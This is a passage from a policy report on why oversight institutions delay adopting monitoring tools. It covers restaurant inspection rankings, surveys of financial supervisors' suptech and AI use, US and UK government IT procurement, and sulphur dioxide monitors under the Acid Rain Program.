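Even so, violations per visit are an incomplete measure of good inspecting. If inspectors go only to restaurants with bad records, those with good records have less reason to stay clean. Inspections should also be fair, and in their 2019 draft, Glaeser and colleagues found that both algorithms were more likely than inspectors to select restaurants serving ethnic cuisine. They warned that a city has to build in its own limits on such targeting, and said their results did not show that inspectors were making poor decisions.

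Targeting tools can also be biased. Ho, who studied inspections in Seattle and the surrounding county, found that proposals to target inspections with big data would move enforcement away from minority and immigrant areas. He warned that targeting could reproduce the digital divide. This could happen if a model relied on online reviews and some communities wrote fewer of them. An inspector who ignored that model's ranking could be protecting customers the data had missed.

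An inspector can be right to depart from the list even if inspectors as a group would have found more violations by following it. The Boston results give little reason to think that most departures were right, but they aren't conclusive, because the trial did not measure deterrence or fairness to neighbourhoods.

### Who gets the ranking?

After the trial, Boston's data team sent inspectors a weekly spreadsheet of the restaurants most likely to have violations. The team was not sure that anyone used it until the system broke and inspectors sent the team many questions about the missing update, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *Finding the Rat*, an article from a Harvard programme on city government. Some inspectors evidently relied on the spreadsheet, but the city ended the programme after a few years and went back to scheduling inspections based on complaints and the number required.

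Other departments had similar trouble. Seven of the 29 in the 2022 interviews had used data to guide inspections, and all those that had tried sophisticated methods had switched to simpler ones. In one department, 39% of the 36 inspectors had never used the tool's recommendations, though only 6% told the department that the tool was not useful. Only four inspectors used the recommendations every week, and most users looked at them monthly, quarterly or when they moved to a new district.

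All 29 departments left the final choice to inspectors, and more than 70% considered this discretion very important. Most believed inspectors knew the restaurants best. Two added that flexibility made the job more satisfying and helped prevent burnout, which matters to a department with too few inspectors.

Chicago's managers had assigned inspections before the city adopted the model, and they continued to do so with the help of its scores, so inspectors did not have to give up a choice. Raed Mansour of the health department said the change went smoothly because the department had altered its practices as little as possible. Inspectors did not see the scores, so they had no ranking to reject. The food protection director still weighed the scores against other knowledge and practical limits, however, and could have left them unused. Chicago and Boston also differed in too many ways for a comparison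 to prove that giving the scores to a manager works better than giving them to inspectors.

Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, proposed in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Analytics with a Side of Discretion* that inspectors be free to depart from a rule that does not fit the situation, provided they record what they did and why. This would preserve their discretion while making it easier to check. He was writing about inspection checklists, but the same practice would suit a ranked list. Boston asked its inspectors for their reasons only after the trial. If they had noted a reason each time they skipped a restaurant, the city could later have inspected a random sample of the skipped restaurants and learned which reasons were good. It might then have added the stadium rule to the model and rejected the one about older restaurants.

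## Which features of a financial authority go with more monitoring tools?

Chicago and Boston are too few cases to show why some institutions use monitoring technology more than others, but financial supervision allows a larger comparison. Gambacorta and colleagues analysed a 2024 survey of 112 central banks, banking supervisors and other financial authorities in 97 countries. Authorities with a unit dedicated to suptech, the digital tools that supervisors use, had about 6.5 more tools in operation than similar authorities without one. The study's headline result is that authorities with three kinds of strategy had 20 or more extra tools, but the size of that effect is unreliable.

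The survey recorded each authority's tools at a single date, so it shows how many tools each authority had, not how long it took to adopt them. An authority may have fewer tools because it adopts them slowly or because it needs fewer.

### How the study counted tools

The survey listed 104 possible uses of suptech, such as detecting insider trading or analysing customers' complaints. For each use, authorities reported whether they had a proof of concept (a test of whether the idea can work), a working prototype or a deployed tool.

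| Stage | Average per authority | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | 4.7 | 35 |
| Working prototype | 2.8 | 32 |
| Deployed tool | 6.9 | 45 |

Deployed tools are probably the most numerous because they accumulate over the years, while a proof of concept ends. The study counted uses rather than separate systems, so a single system that does five of the listed jobs could count as five tools.

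Many authorities reported nothing at all, and a few reported dozens of tools. Gambacorta and colleagues therefore used a hurdle model, which separates having any tool from having many. The first step estimates the probability that an authority has at least one tool, based on its size, its type, its region and its country's financial development. The second step looks only at authorities that have at least one and estimates how many, also taking into account their strategies, their organisation and whether they have a dedicated unit. The probability that an authority has exactly y tools is:

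P(Y = y) = (1 − π) × f(y) / (1 − f(0)), for y = 1, 2, 3, …

Here π is the probability of having no tools, and f is the negative binomial, a standard distribution for counts that allows a few authorities to have far more tools than the rest. Dividing by 1 − f(0) rescales f to cover only counts of one or more, because π already accounts for the zeros. Suppose 40% of authorities of some type have no tools, and f gives a probability of 20% to zero tools and 5% to five. The chance that one of these authorities has exactly five tools is then 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.8 = 3.75%.

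### Dedicated units and size

About half the authorities had a dedicated unit. Having one was associated with 3.8 more proofs of concept and 6.5 more deployed tools, though the margin of error puts the second figure anywhere from about 2.5 to 10.5. Other ways of organising the work had no clear link to deployment. For example, authorities that developed tools through a central hub had deployed about as many as those that relied on their IT departments.

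An authority with twice the staff of another was only about six percentage points more likely to have a prototype, and the evidence for this is weak. Among authorities that already had tools, the larger ones did not have noticeably more. Banking supervisors outside central banks were about 23 percentage points more likely than central banks to have deployed a tool, though this evidence is also weak. Gambacorta and colleagues suggest the reason may be that supervision in these bodies does not compete with a central bank's other work for money and staff.

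A dedicated unit could plausibly increase deployment, because its staff are responsible for finishing projects that others start. But the causation could also run the other way, since an authority with fifteen tools needs people to maintain them and may set up a unit to do so. Or a determined chief executive with a large budget may pay for both the unit and the tools. The model does not include the authority's budget, so it can't rule out this last explanation.

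Another problem is that some authorities have broader responsibilities than others. A supervisor of banks, insurers and stock markets can use far more of the 104 items than a supervisor of banks alone, and has more reason to set up a central unit, but the study puts both in the same category. Some of the 6.5 tools may therefore reflect what these authorities supervise. Testing the effect of a unit properly would require knowing when each authority created its unit and deployed each tool, and then comparing these authorities over the same years with authorities that had no unit.

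### Do three strategies bring twenty more tools?

The study covered three kinds of strategy. About a third of the authorities had a data governance strategy, which sets rules for the quality, security and use of data. About a third had a digital transformation strategy, which modernises the authority's systems and skills, and a quarter had a suptech strategy, which plans the supervisory tools themselves.

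These are the study's estimates for deployed tools:

| Strategy or combination | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Data governance | −8.1 |
| Suptech | −8.3 |
| Digital transformation | −9.4 |
| Data governance and suptech | +15.4 |
| Data governance and digital transformation | +16.4 |
| Suptech and digital transformation | +17.0 |
| All three | +24.3 |

Gambacorta and colleagues conclude that a single strategy is not enough and that strategies work when authorities combine them. They interpret the last line as the full difference between an authority with all three strategies and one with none, which they put at about 20 tools in their summary.

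That reading is probably wrong. The study calls the last four lines interactions. In such models, an interaction usually applies in addition to the terms for its parts, so all seven lines would apply to an authority with all three strategies. Adding them gives −25.8 + 48.8 + 24.3, or about 47 extra tools, but no authority in the sample had more than 45 tools in total.

The same arithmetic undermines the claim about combinations. An authority with data governance and suptech strategies would have 1.0 fewer tools than an authority with no strategy (−8.1 − 8.3 + 15.4 = −1.0), and the other two pairs of strategies give about the same result. Two strategies would therefore be no better than none, yet adding the third would add 48 tools.

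The study does not explain its coding, so each line may instead apply only to authorities with exactly that combination. In that case, 24.3 is the right figure for all three strategies, but moving from one strategy to two would add about 24 tools, more than three times what the average authority has. Adding the lines is also only a rough check, because effects in this kind of model multiply. Neither reading gives a believable effect size, and the sample may be too small to produce one. Only 29 authorities had a suptech strategy, so at most 29 had all three, and a few very active ones could strongly influence the result.

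The study's finding on obstacles to designing and introducing tools has the same weakness. It reports that authorities with all three strategies faced 1.4 fewer obstacles, when the average was 7.8, but adding the seven terms reduces the difference to about half an obstacle.

The direction of the effect may still be right. Chiu and Prenio (2026), in *High expectation but low integration*, surveyed 43 financial authorities about whether their supervision systems were connected to one another. About two thirds of those with connected systems had all three strategies, compared with 40% of the rest. But with only 23 authorities in one group and 20 in the other, a gap this size could be due to chance.

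Timing could also explain part of the pattern. An authority that has just written its first strategy probably has many experiments under way and few tools in operation. This would fit the finding that a suptech strategy alone went with about seven more proofs of concept but fewer deployed tools. Gambacorta and colleagues prefer the explanation, suggested by Prenio in 2024, that such strategies focus on experiments and neglect deployment. A survey taken at one date isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

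### Three surveys from 2026

Two other surveys published in 2026 covered different authorities and questions. IOSCO (2026) reported on how securities regulators used suptech. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance compared financial regulators' use of AI with that of financial firms.

| Survey | Respondents | When they answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu and Prenio | 43 authorities | February–April 2026 | 8 had fully connected systems and 15 partly connected ones |
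| IOSCO | 49 securities regulators | March–April 2025 | Most had only partly carried out their strategies |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 130 regulators, 352 firms | October 2025–January 2026 | 20% of regulators and 40% of firms had advanced AI adoption |

All three relied on institutions' self-reports, and authorities that had made progress were probably more likely to respond. The IOSCO results were also more than a year old when published, which is a long time for AI.

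The survey findings seem to conflict on whether poorer countries lag behind. Marlene Amstad, who chairs the Swiss financial regulator that led the IOSCO survey, said in *The Global State of SupTech* (2026) that small authorities and those in emerging markets often move fastest. But in the Cambridge survey, 10% of regulators in emerging and developing economies had reached advanced AI adoption, compared with 33% in advanced economies. Half of the emerging-market authorities that Chiu and Prenio surveyed had unconnected systems, compared with less than a quarter elsewhere.

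The most likely explanation is that the surveys measured different things. Amstad's claim rests largely on how far authorities had carried out their strategies, while the other two surveys covered systems and AI in use. An authority can be far along in carrying out its strategy and still have few working tools.

The two surveys also give different answers about money. In *SupTech*, Amstad (2025) reports that over half of the securities regulators named limited funds as the main barrier to closing their technology gaps. None of Chiu and Prenio's respondents gave lack of budget as a reason for leaving their systems unconnected, and about two thirds of those without connected systems said that their separate systems already met their needs. These answers are compatible, because an authority that sees no need for a project has no reason to cite a lack of budget for it. Small regulators were more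 likely to have a dedicated suptech budget (63%, compared with 51% of all respondents), but this doesn't show that the budgets were adequate.

### Few tools for new risks

Authorities in the BIS study had deployed the most tools for overseeing the soundness of banks, insurers and markets, on which they have collected data for decades, and the fewest for newer risks such as climate change, cyberattacks and crypto-assets. Gambacorta and colleagues suggest that a lack of data may be holding back tools for the newer risks.

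The IOSCO survey found a similar gap for crypto markets, where 35% of regulators were strongly interested in monitoring tools but only 18% were using any. This was the largest such gap in any area. Amstad suggested that this may be because crypto-assets spread faster than regulators expected and because many countries are still changing their rules for them. Unsettled rules would make a tool hard to design, because the regulator does not yet know what it will have to check or what data firms will have to supply.

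Authorities therefore have the fewest tools for the markets that change fastest. A count of all tools doesn't show this, since an authority could have thirty tools for banks and none for crypto-assets.

### Old systems and sceptical staff

A supervisor assessing a bank may need its financial returns, the findings of several inspections and years of correspondence. Many authorities keep these in separate systems, and some of the correspondence is in one employee's inbox. Connecting the systems would let every supervisor work from the same records and let software search all of them.

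When Chiu and Prenio asked authorities for their three main difficulties in doing this, old IT systems, systems that could not exchange data, and poor data quality were each chosen by more than 40%. But in interviews, eight authorities mentioned problems with staff more often than problems with technology. Good supervisors are sceptical and risk-averse, which can also make them slow to accept a new way of working. They resist more when the changes seem to come from a supplier that knows little about supervision.

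More than 70% of respondents said that support from senior management and cooperation between departments helped most. That is the opinion of people who work on such projects, and nobody has compared otherwise similar projects with and without this support.

An authority that starts from scratch has fewer old systems to replace, but it still needs years to build new ones. The European Central Bank took over the supervision of large euro-area banks in 2014 and has been building its main system, IMAS, ever since. By 2026 IMAS supported just over 70% of its supervisory processes, and the bank was training about 1,000 staff a year to use it and related tools. The central bank of Brazil has been developing its own system since about 2015 and has released each part when it was ready. Its supervisors could use the communication system before the risk assessment module was finished, whereas the Consolidated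 Audit Trail was of limited use until every exchange and broker had joined.

### Dependence on suppliers

Few companies understand financial supervision well. Authorities told Chiu and Prenio that even a suitable supplier needed time to learn their procedures, and that supervisors could spend months teaching the consultants and still get a disappointing product. Suppliers also build their own models into what they sell, which makes it hard for an authority to switch suppliers. Many authorities appear to be choosing the same supplier, so one company's failure could affect supervision in several countries at once.

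Half of the securities regulators in the IOSCO survey saw dependence on outside companies as a major risk. The concern was stronger among small regulators and those in emerging markets, according to Amstad's talk in Mumbai, *SupTech* (2025), because they have fewer technical staff of their own. Yet buying a finished product is often the quickest way for them to get a tool. Chiu and Prenio advise buying technology and expertise separately where possible, and choosing systems built on open standards so that an authority can replace one part without rebuilding the rest.

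Gambacorta and colleagues found that authorities relying entirely on outside suppliers were 62 percentage points less likely to have AI tools or be exploring them than those that built their own. They also found that authorities using a public cloud (computing power rented from a company such as Amazon or Microsoft) were 47 percentage points more likely to have or be exploring AI tools than those using no cloud.

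Both results are weak. The comparison of suppliers covers 36 authorities, and the model controls for roughly twenty of their characteristics. The cloud comparison covers 45 authorities, only five of which used a public cloud. If two of those five had answered differently, the result could have disappeared. Causation is also uncertain, because an authority that wants to use AI has a reason to rent computing power and hire its own developers.

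### How much regulators know about firms' use of AI

The Cambridge survey's overall figures for advanced adoption exaggerate how far regulators are behind banks, because more than half of the firms surveyed were fintechs, companies built around financial technology. Of the fintechs, 47% had reached advanced adoption, compared with 30% of banks and other traditional institutions. Regulators were ten percentage points behind the traditional institutions and twenty behind the surveyed firms as a whole.

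Most regulators' use of AI was also at an early stage. They most often used it to detect market misconduct. Of the regulators for which this was relevant, 31% were using AI for it in some form, but only 9% had fully deployed it. 63% of regulators found it difficult to measure AI's value, which would make it hard to justify moving from a pilot to full use.

The survey also asked regulators what data they collected on AI in the firms they oversee.

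| Data on firms' AI | Collect it now | No plans to within two years |
|---|---|---|
| How much firms use AI | 24% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 45% |
| Discrimination or bias | 5% | 59% |
| AI causing markets to move together | 5% | 57% |

The figures for bias are the most surprising, because half of the regulators ranked it among the five greatest risks of AI in finance. The figures may partly reflect how hard bias is to measure. To find it in lending decisions, for example, a regulator would need to know which applicants a bank rejected and whether they belonged to legally protected groups.

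A regulator without data on the models firms use may still learn about one bank's models during an inspection. But it can't easily tell whether twenty banks rely on the same supplier, or whether their models would all trigger sales of the same assets in a crisis. Better software would not solve this until the regulator required firms to report which models they use and what they use them for.

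## Why do institutions wait even when a tool works?

Many institutions went for years without a tool that already worked elsewhere. BMI began using recognition data for radio almost fifteen years after BDS's field tests, and Boston gave up rankings that had found more violations than its inspectors' own choices did. Surveys of financial authorities show which ones have more tools, but not why the others wait.

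Several explanations fit these delays, and they call for different remedies. For example, hiring more purchasing staff will not help an institution that has no reason to buy. A useful explanation has to make a prediction that could turn out to be false.

### The institution pays and others gain

Suppose an institution adopts a tool once the yearly benefit that it captures for itself exceeds the yearly cost. In this invented example, the tool costs 40 a year at first and gets 15% cheaper every year. It is worth 50 a year to society, so society would gain from having it immediately. But the institution captures only 10 of the 50, so it waits until the cost has fallen to 10:

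40 × 0.85^t = 10, so t = ln(10/40) / ln(0.85) ≈ 8.5 years

An institution that captured a benefit of 20 would wait about 4.3 years. Each doubling of the captured benefit brings adoption forward by 4.3 years, and halving the starting cost does the same. Over the 8.5 years, society forgoes a net benefit of about 240.

ASCAP's cost rule was similar, except that it compared the cost of counting with a medium's revenue. Tax authorities may gain less from collecting more tax than they seem to. Greenberg's *Is Digital Transforming Driving Up HMRC Tax Collecting Costs?* reports that HMRC, the UK tax authority, spent £563 million more on collecting tax in 2023–24 than in 2019–20, after inflation, while the government's tax yield rose by £113 billion. The extra spending did not cause all of that rise. The money comes out of HMRC's budget, but the revenue goes to the government as a whole, so HMRC has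 less reason to invest than the government does.

If the rule is right, institutions that keep more of the gain should adopt earlier than others facing the same cost. SESAC fits this prediction because its fees from some Spanish-language stations depended on the count. Chile and Italy fit less well, because both governments keep their VAT but Italy required electronic invoices much later. The rule also assumes that costs fall. The Consolidated Audit Trail became cheaper per event, but its total cost grew with trading, so an institution waiting for the total cost of a similar system to fall could end up never adopting it.

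### When waiting is worth money

Even an institution that captures the whole benefit may do better to wait. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. Future money is discounted at 10% a year.

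- Build now: −800 + 1,100 = $300
- Wait a year and build only if the price rises: 0.5 × (−800/1.1 + 1,500) = $386

Waiting is worth $86 more than building now. The firm loses the first year's sale, but it avoids spending $800 on a factory that may turn out to be worth $550. Waiting is better only if the firm can't recover its money after building and is free to invest later. Even then, the firm should build immediately if the factory costs less than $642.

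The usual advice to invest whenever benefits exceed costs can therefore be badly wrong. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found in simulations that, under reasonable assumptions, it was best to wait until benefits were twice the costs. Dixit and Pindyck later developed the theory in *Investment under Uncertainty*. If the institution in the invented example waited until its benefit was twice the cost, it would adopt after almost 13 years instead of 8.5. The comparison is rough, because waiting has this extra value only for spending that can't be recovered, and the institution could stop paying a yearly cost.

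Adopting monitoring technology includes spending on software built for one data format and on training staff to use it. If the standard is still unsettled, an institution that adopts early risks wasting that money. A senior official at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole US government, made this argument about AI. The official compared today's suppliers to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to the next AltaVista just before a Google overtakes it. The warning appears in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

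If the value of waiting explains the delays, institutions should hesitate over systems built to order but quickly adopt tools they can rent and cancel. Federal agencies do often buy AI as a service, and their use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024. But AI also improved a great deal in that time, which alone could explain the growth. Renting also doesn't remove all the risk. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they could not share an AI system's damage assessments with state partners because they had not obtained the data rights when they awarded the contract.

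Boston's simple ranking is harder to explain this way, because the ranking needed only a spreadsheet and the city could have stopped using it at any time. Boston would have gained almost nothing by waiting for a lower price or a common standard.

### Officials answer for the mistakes people can see

An official who wants to avoid criticism may reject a tool that would do far more good than harm. Suppose a tax authority's software flags 1,000 firms for evasion, and 950 of them are guilty. The 50 innocent firms will complain to newspapers and members of parliament. If the authority never uses the software, the 950 evaders will keep quiet, and nobody will blame the authority for missing them.

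*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models officials who care about the public, but whose wish to avoid criticism leads them to keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes out of sight. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bureaucratic minimal squawk behaviour*, the officials are on short contracts and worry about their next job. Regulated firms take advantage of this by publicising the flaws in decisions that go against them.

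Leaver tested the idea of blame avoidance on the US state commissions that regulate electricity prices. A rival theory, capture, holds that regulators gradually come to side with the industry, which suggests that long terms of office should be bad for customers. The published version of *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009) reports that commissions with longer terms reviewed companies' rates more often, and that households had lower electricity bills. This supports blame avoidance over capture, but states with longer terms may differ in other ways, and the commissions were setting prices, not choosing monitoring tools.

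If institutions wait to avoid blame, we would expect them to adopt tools more readily when the tools' mistakes stay private. If a ranking of restaurants to inspect is wrong, an inspector wastes a visit, but someone wrongly sent an automatic fine will complain. Chicago adopted its ranking quickly, which fits this prediction, though one city is weak evidence.

A monitoring tool can also reveal the failures of the institution that uses it. At the invented fisheries authority, trackers flagged 300 entries into closed waters that inspectors never followed up. Before the trackers, there was no such list for a journalist to find. This risk should make institutions with too few inspectors especially reluctant to install monitoring tools. But Chicago adopted its model even though it was badly short of inspectors.

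### Slow purchasing, scarce experts and old computers

An institution may want a tool and still be unable to get it quickly. Senior officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a contract under the standard federal rules can take two years to award, including up to a year for approval. They said that at this pace agencies were no longer buying innovation.

All five agencies that GAO examined were short of technical experts. One team at the Department of Veterans Affairs had so few that it struggled to write criteria for choosing a supplier. Agencies can save time by ordering through an existing contract, but then they have less say over the terms. A team that did this to meet its deadlines could not require the supplier to keep testing the software after the purchase.

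Maintaining existing computer systems leaves agencies less money for new tools. The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and agencies typically report spending about 80% of their IT budgets on operations and maintenance, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025). In 2019 GAO listed the ten critical old systems most in need of replacement or modernisation, and by February 2025 agencies had finished work on three. A newer list includes two Treasury systems that are 59 and 51 years old. Both belong to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, and one holds businesses' tax records, according to National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*. A tool for finding tax evasion may have to get its data from systems like these.

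The IRS also shows how much depends on purchasing staff. Its system for scanning businesses' paper returns could not process the new tax year's returns at any point in the 2026 filing season. Officials said the departure of experienced IT purchasing staff had delayed requests for necessary updates, according to GAO's *2026 Filing Season* (2026). The IRS sent 3.7 million returns to outside companies for scanning, up from 443,000 the year before. It was also short of processing staff, and employers' quarterly returns took an average of 72 days to process, up from 45 in 2025.

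Changes of plan also cause delays. *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Achieving Paperless Processing*, by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, describes how the IRS received an order in April 2025 to stop building its own paperless processing system and start a different programme. The new programme's first contracts then raised concerns because there had been no competitive bidding, and holding a competition caused another delay. GAO reported that the IRS also drafted nine technology initiatives to replace 23 earlier programmes, and that many projects remained paused or cancelled.

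British auditors describe similar problems. The National Audit Office's (NAO) *HM Revenue & Customs Overview 2024-25* (2025) reports that HMRC's work on its old systems is taking longer and costing more than HMRC expected, and that in March 2025 HMRC rated its own staffing and skills as a "red" risk. Making Tax Digital, HMRC's programme to move tax records and returns onto software, is several years late, and the auditors expect it to cost five times as much as planned, according to Computer Weekly. The NAO's *Public services can benefit from government improving how it works* reports that the government has too few people who know how to buy digital technology. Public bodies are trying to recruit people with these skills while under pressure to cut costs, according to the NAO's *Effective government workforce planning is key*. That pressure probably makes it hard to match private-sector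 pay.

If these constraints were the main cause of delay, most of the delay would come after an institution commits to a tool, and more money or staff would shorten it. The audits are good evidence that institutions build tools slowly, but weaker evidence about why some never commit to one. None of the financial authorities that Chiu and Prenio surveyed blamed a lack of budget for leaving their systems unconnected.

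### Resistance from the overseen

The people and firms being monitored can also delay adoption. Some withhold their help, as some British club owners did with recognition devices. Others try to change the rules, as financial firms did when they persuaded the SEC to give up real-time reporting.

Political scientists have studied how interest groups influence rules across many US agencies. In the Niskanen Center interview *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the host describes research by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies change their rules in response to interest groups' comments, especially comments from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. Potter found that agencies under pressure from interest groups protect their proposals from scrutiny by making them complicated and keeping the process short. An agency may have good reason to change a rule after an objection, because firms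 often know better than the regulator what compliance will cost.

Resistance should cause the longest delays where a tool needs the cooperation of organised firms that would bear its cost. The contrast between MIDAS and the Consolidated Audit Trail fits this. But adoption can be slow even without opposition. Other cities were slow to take up Chicago's prediction model, even though restaurants had nothing to install.

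### What US cities did with letters that worked

The US cities that DellaVigna and colleagues studied faced few of these obstacles, because the changes they tested to letters and messages were cheap and already had legal and political approval. Even so, the cities kept the change after only 20 of 73 trials.

Cities kept 38% of the changes in the top third by size of effect and 17% of those in the bottom third, but chance could explain the difference. Larger cities and those with a certificate for using data well kept changes only slightly more often than others. Cities kept 33% of changes when someone who had worked on the trial was still in the department and 19% when everyone who had worked on it had left, though this difference could also be due to chance.

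Whether a city kept using the letter or message it had tested depended most on whether it had already been sending one before the trial. Cities kept the new version 67% of the time if they had, but only 12% of the time if they had created the communication for the trial. That is a gap of 55 percentage points, whereas 118 researchers, nudge-unit staff and others had predicted 11 on average before seeing the results.

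The study's percentages can be converted into numbers of trials:

| | Statistically significant benefit | No significant benefit |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent the communication | Kept 9 of 10 | Kept 5 of 11 |
| Communication was new | Kept 1 of 23 | Kept 5 of 29 |

Cities responded to evidence when they already had a routine for using it. They kept nearly all the successful changes to existing letters but dropped 22 of the 23 new communications that had worked.

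DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. When a city already sends a letter every year, somebody has the job of sending it, and changing the wording takes little effort. Sending a new letter means giving somebody an extra task. When cities did not adopt a new communication, they always stopped sending one altogether rather than using different wording.

Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Printing costs can't explain the gap, because it was about the same for emails and texts as for paper. Differences between well-run and badly run cities can't either, because the gap was just as large between trials within the same city. Existing letters were more often about collecting money, which a city might care about more, but the gap remained after the researchers controlled for policy area. But they did not choose at random which communications would be new,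 so some unmeasured difference could still explain the gap.

The researchers also asked officials what would help them adopt successful changes. Officials gave the highest rating to decision-makers making adoption a priority, and the lowest to stronger evidence and reminders. One said that evaluation had been an "extra" on top of people's regular jobs. The researchers estimated that the cities achieved about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting every change with a positive effect.

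Cities also kept some changes that had not worked, and a Japanese study suggests why. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa, 2025) reports a trial of 808 people in which financial rewards increased walking by about 1,000 steps a day, while charitable incentives had no effect. Yet the 2,400 local officials and company employees surveyed greatly overestimated the effect of the charitable incentives. They also gave weight to outcomes other than walking when choosing between policies. An institution can likewise reject a tool that works because it values something the trial did not measure. Health departments' support for inspectors' discretion may be an example.

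### Does this apply to monitoring technology?

An existing routine may also matter for monitoring technology, though the cities' 27% adoption rate probably doesn't carry over. Kremer and colleagues, cited by DellaVigna and colleagues, found that development projects funded by the US government were three times as likely to spread widely when they used an existing distribution network, though those projects may also have been cheaper. In Brazil, cities seemed to be more persuaded by evidence about tax reminders if they already sent them, but the estimate is imprecise and another model fits the data about as well.

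Chicago's prediction model and PRS's festival devices fit the pattern, because each supplied better information for a job somebody was already doing. But both had other advantages too. PRS, for example, had only a small number of festival sites to cover. A fair test would use many tools of similar cost. Before anyone decided whether to adopt them, researchers would record which ones would feed into an existing task.

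### How to tell prudence from inertia

Some people would argue, with evidence, that much of this delay is sensible. The National Audit Office found that British government teams often rush to award digital contracts before they fully understand what they need. NS&I, the UK government's savings bank, began a high-risk digital programme in 2020 without the skills to carry it out. By 2026 the programme had achieved little, according to the Committee of Public Accounts' *NS&I's transformation programme* (2026). NS&I would have been wise to wait until it had hired the right people. It is not an oversight institution, but a regulator without the right skills could make the same mistake.

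A prudent institution should be able to say what it is waiting for, such as a price, a technical standard or a trial result, and it should act when that arrives. The length of a delay doesn't show whether it was prudent. If an authority promises to buy once the cost falls below €2 million, its parliament can check whether it keeps that promise, whereas an authority that is waiting for the technology to "mature" can wait indefinitely.

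An institution that waits should also be learning in the meantime. In 2026 GAO found that the four departments and agencies whose AI purchases it reviewed in depth were not systematically collecting lessons from those purchases. These four were already buying AI, but an agency that postponed a purchase to learn from their experience would have had little to study.

A prudent institution should be slow to adopt expensive systems that are hard to reverse and quick to adopt cheap ones it has already tested. The US cities were slow to adopt their new letters even though they had little left to learn about whether the letters worked and could have stopped sending them at any time. Inertia explains that delay better than prudence does. Caution about the design of a system like the Consolidated Audit Trail was easier to justify, because thousands of firms would have to build software to match it.

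A delay can also be prudent for the institution and still be bad for the public. In the invented example, the institution was right to wait 8.5 years given its own costs and benefits, even though the tool was worth more to society than it cost from the first day. Giving the institution a larger share of the benefit or paying part of the cost would have shortened the wait, but better judgement inside the institution would not have.

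## What shortened the delay?

Italy took fourteen years to decide to make electronic invoices compulsory for private sales, and about one year to introduce them. US regulators took nearly as long to adopt a binding rule for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), but building the system then took another twelve years. Factors that speed up a decision may not speed up its implementation.

| | Music royalties | Electronic invoicing | US audit trail | Restaurant inspections |
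|---|---|---|---|---|
| First working use | 1989, BDS field tests | 2003, Chile | Late 1990s, OATS | 2014, Chicago's trial |
| Decision delay | SESAC 4 years; BMI up to 15 | Italy 14 years | About 13 years | Chicago under 4 months |
| Build delay | BMI about 1 year | Italy about 1 year; Chile 4 years from its mandate | 12 years | Chicago almost none |
| Coverage | Hundreds of radio stations at BMI, alongside its sample | Nearly all domestic sales in Italy | US stocks and options, but not futures | Chicago's 15,000 or so food establishments |
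| Who gained | Songwriters whom the samples had missed | Treasuries | Regulators and investors | Customers, if the ranking worked |
| Who paid | Members, through overheads | Governments and firms | Exchanges, later brokers too | The city, with help from a grant |
| What set off the decision | SESAC's need for members; BMI's two-year test | Evasion and, in Latin America, often a fiscal crisis | The 2010 crash, at least in public | A two-month trial |

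Chicago looks quick partly because it developed its own tool, so there was no earlier user to measure its delay against. The same is true of Chile. Later adopters are a better guide to how long adoption takes, and only one other local government adopted Chicago's code in the fourteen months after its release.

Two cases from pollution control provide a check, because both moved quickly once somebody had made the decision.

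### Chimney monitors at US power plants

Congress created the Acid Rain Program in November 1990, and by the mid-1990s more than 2,000 boilers and turbines had working monitors. A power plant in the programme needs one allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits in a year. Plants can trade allowances, so somebody has to count every ton. The monitors measure the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the chimney gas and how fast the gas flows. Multiplying the two gives the amount emitted.

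*In-Stack Continuous Monitoring of Emissions from Stationary Sources* (Arledge, Carter and colleagues, 1975), a study for California's air regulator, found that suitable monitors were already available for $10,000 to $20,000. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already required monitors at some new plants. It had also proposed that plants send in all their readings, but many plants and state regulators called the proposal excessive. In *Emission Monitoring Requirements and Revisions to Performance Testing Methods* (1975), the EPA settled for reports of emissions above the limit, partly to avoid storing so much data.

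The United States took fifteen years, counting from 1975, to require a complete emissions record from existing plants. Emissions trading probably ended the delay, because it put a price on every ton emitted. Computers had also become much better at handling the data by 1990, and that alone might have persuaded EPA.

Construction went much faster. The law gave the first group of plants 36 months to install monitors and the rest until January 1995 (U.S. Code, 2011). The first group consisted mainly of 263 large, dirty units that had produced 57% of the industry's sulphur dioxide in 1985. EPA published its detailed rules nearly eight months late, in January 1993, which left these plants ten months to comply. EPA (1994) later gave gas-fired and oil-fired units more time to certify their monitors for two other gases. Several parties challenged the rules in court but did not settle until April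 1995, after the last installation deadline (Federal Register).

In the programme's second year, 98% of the monitors met the accuracy standard on their first attempt, and the typical sulphur dioxide monitor was available 99% of the time. These figures come from EPA's *1996 Compliance Report* (1997), in which the agency assessed its own programme. Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, who worked at EPA, say in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* (2006) that achieving the highest data quality took several years of work with the plants.

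Plants had to pay for the monitors, and they also lost money whenever a monitor stopped. If a plant has no acceptable data for a period, the law treats it as having run without pollution controls then. Suppose a plant normally emits 1 ton an hour but would emit 10 without its controls. If its monitor fails for 20 hours and it has no other evidence, it has to account for 200 tons instead of 20. At $100 per allowance, roughly the price in early 1997, the extra 180 tons cost $18,000. EPA's detailed rules are more gradual, and under them the assumed emissions rise the more often a monitor has been out of service.

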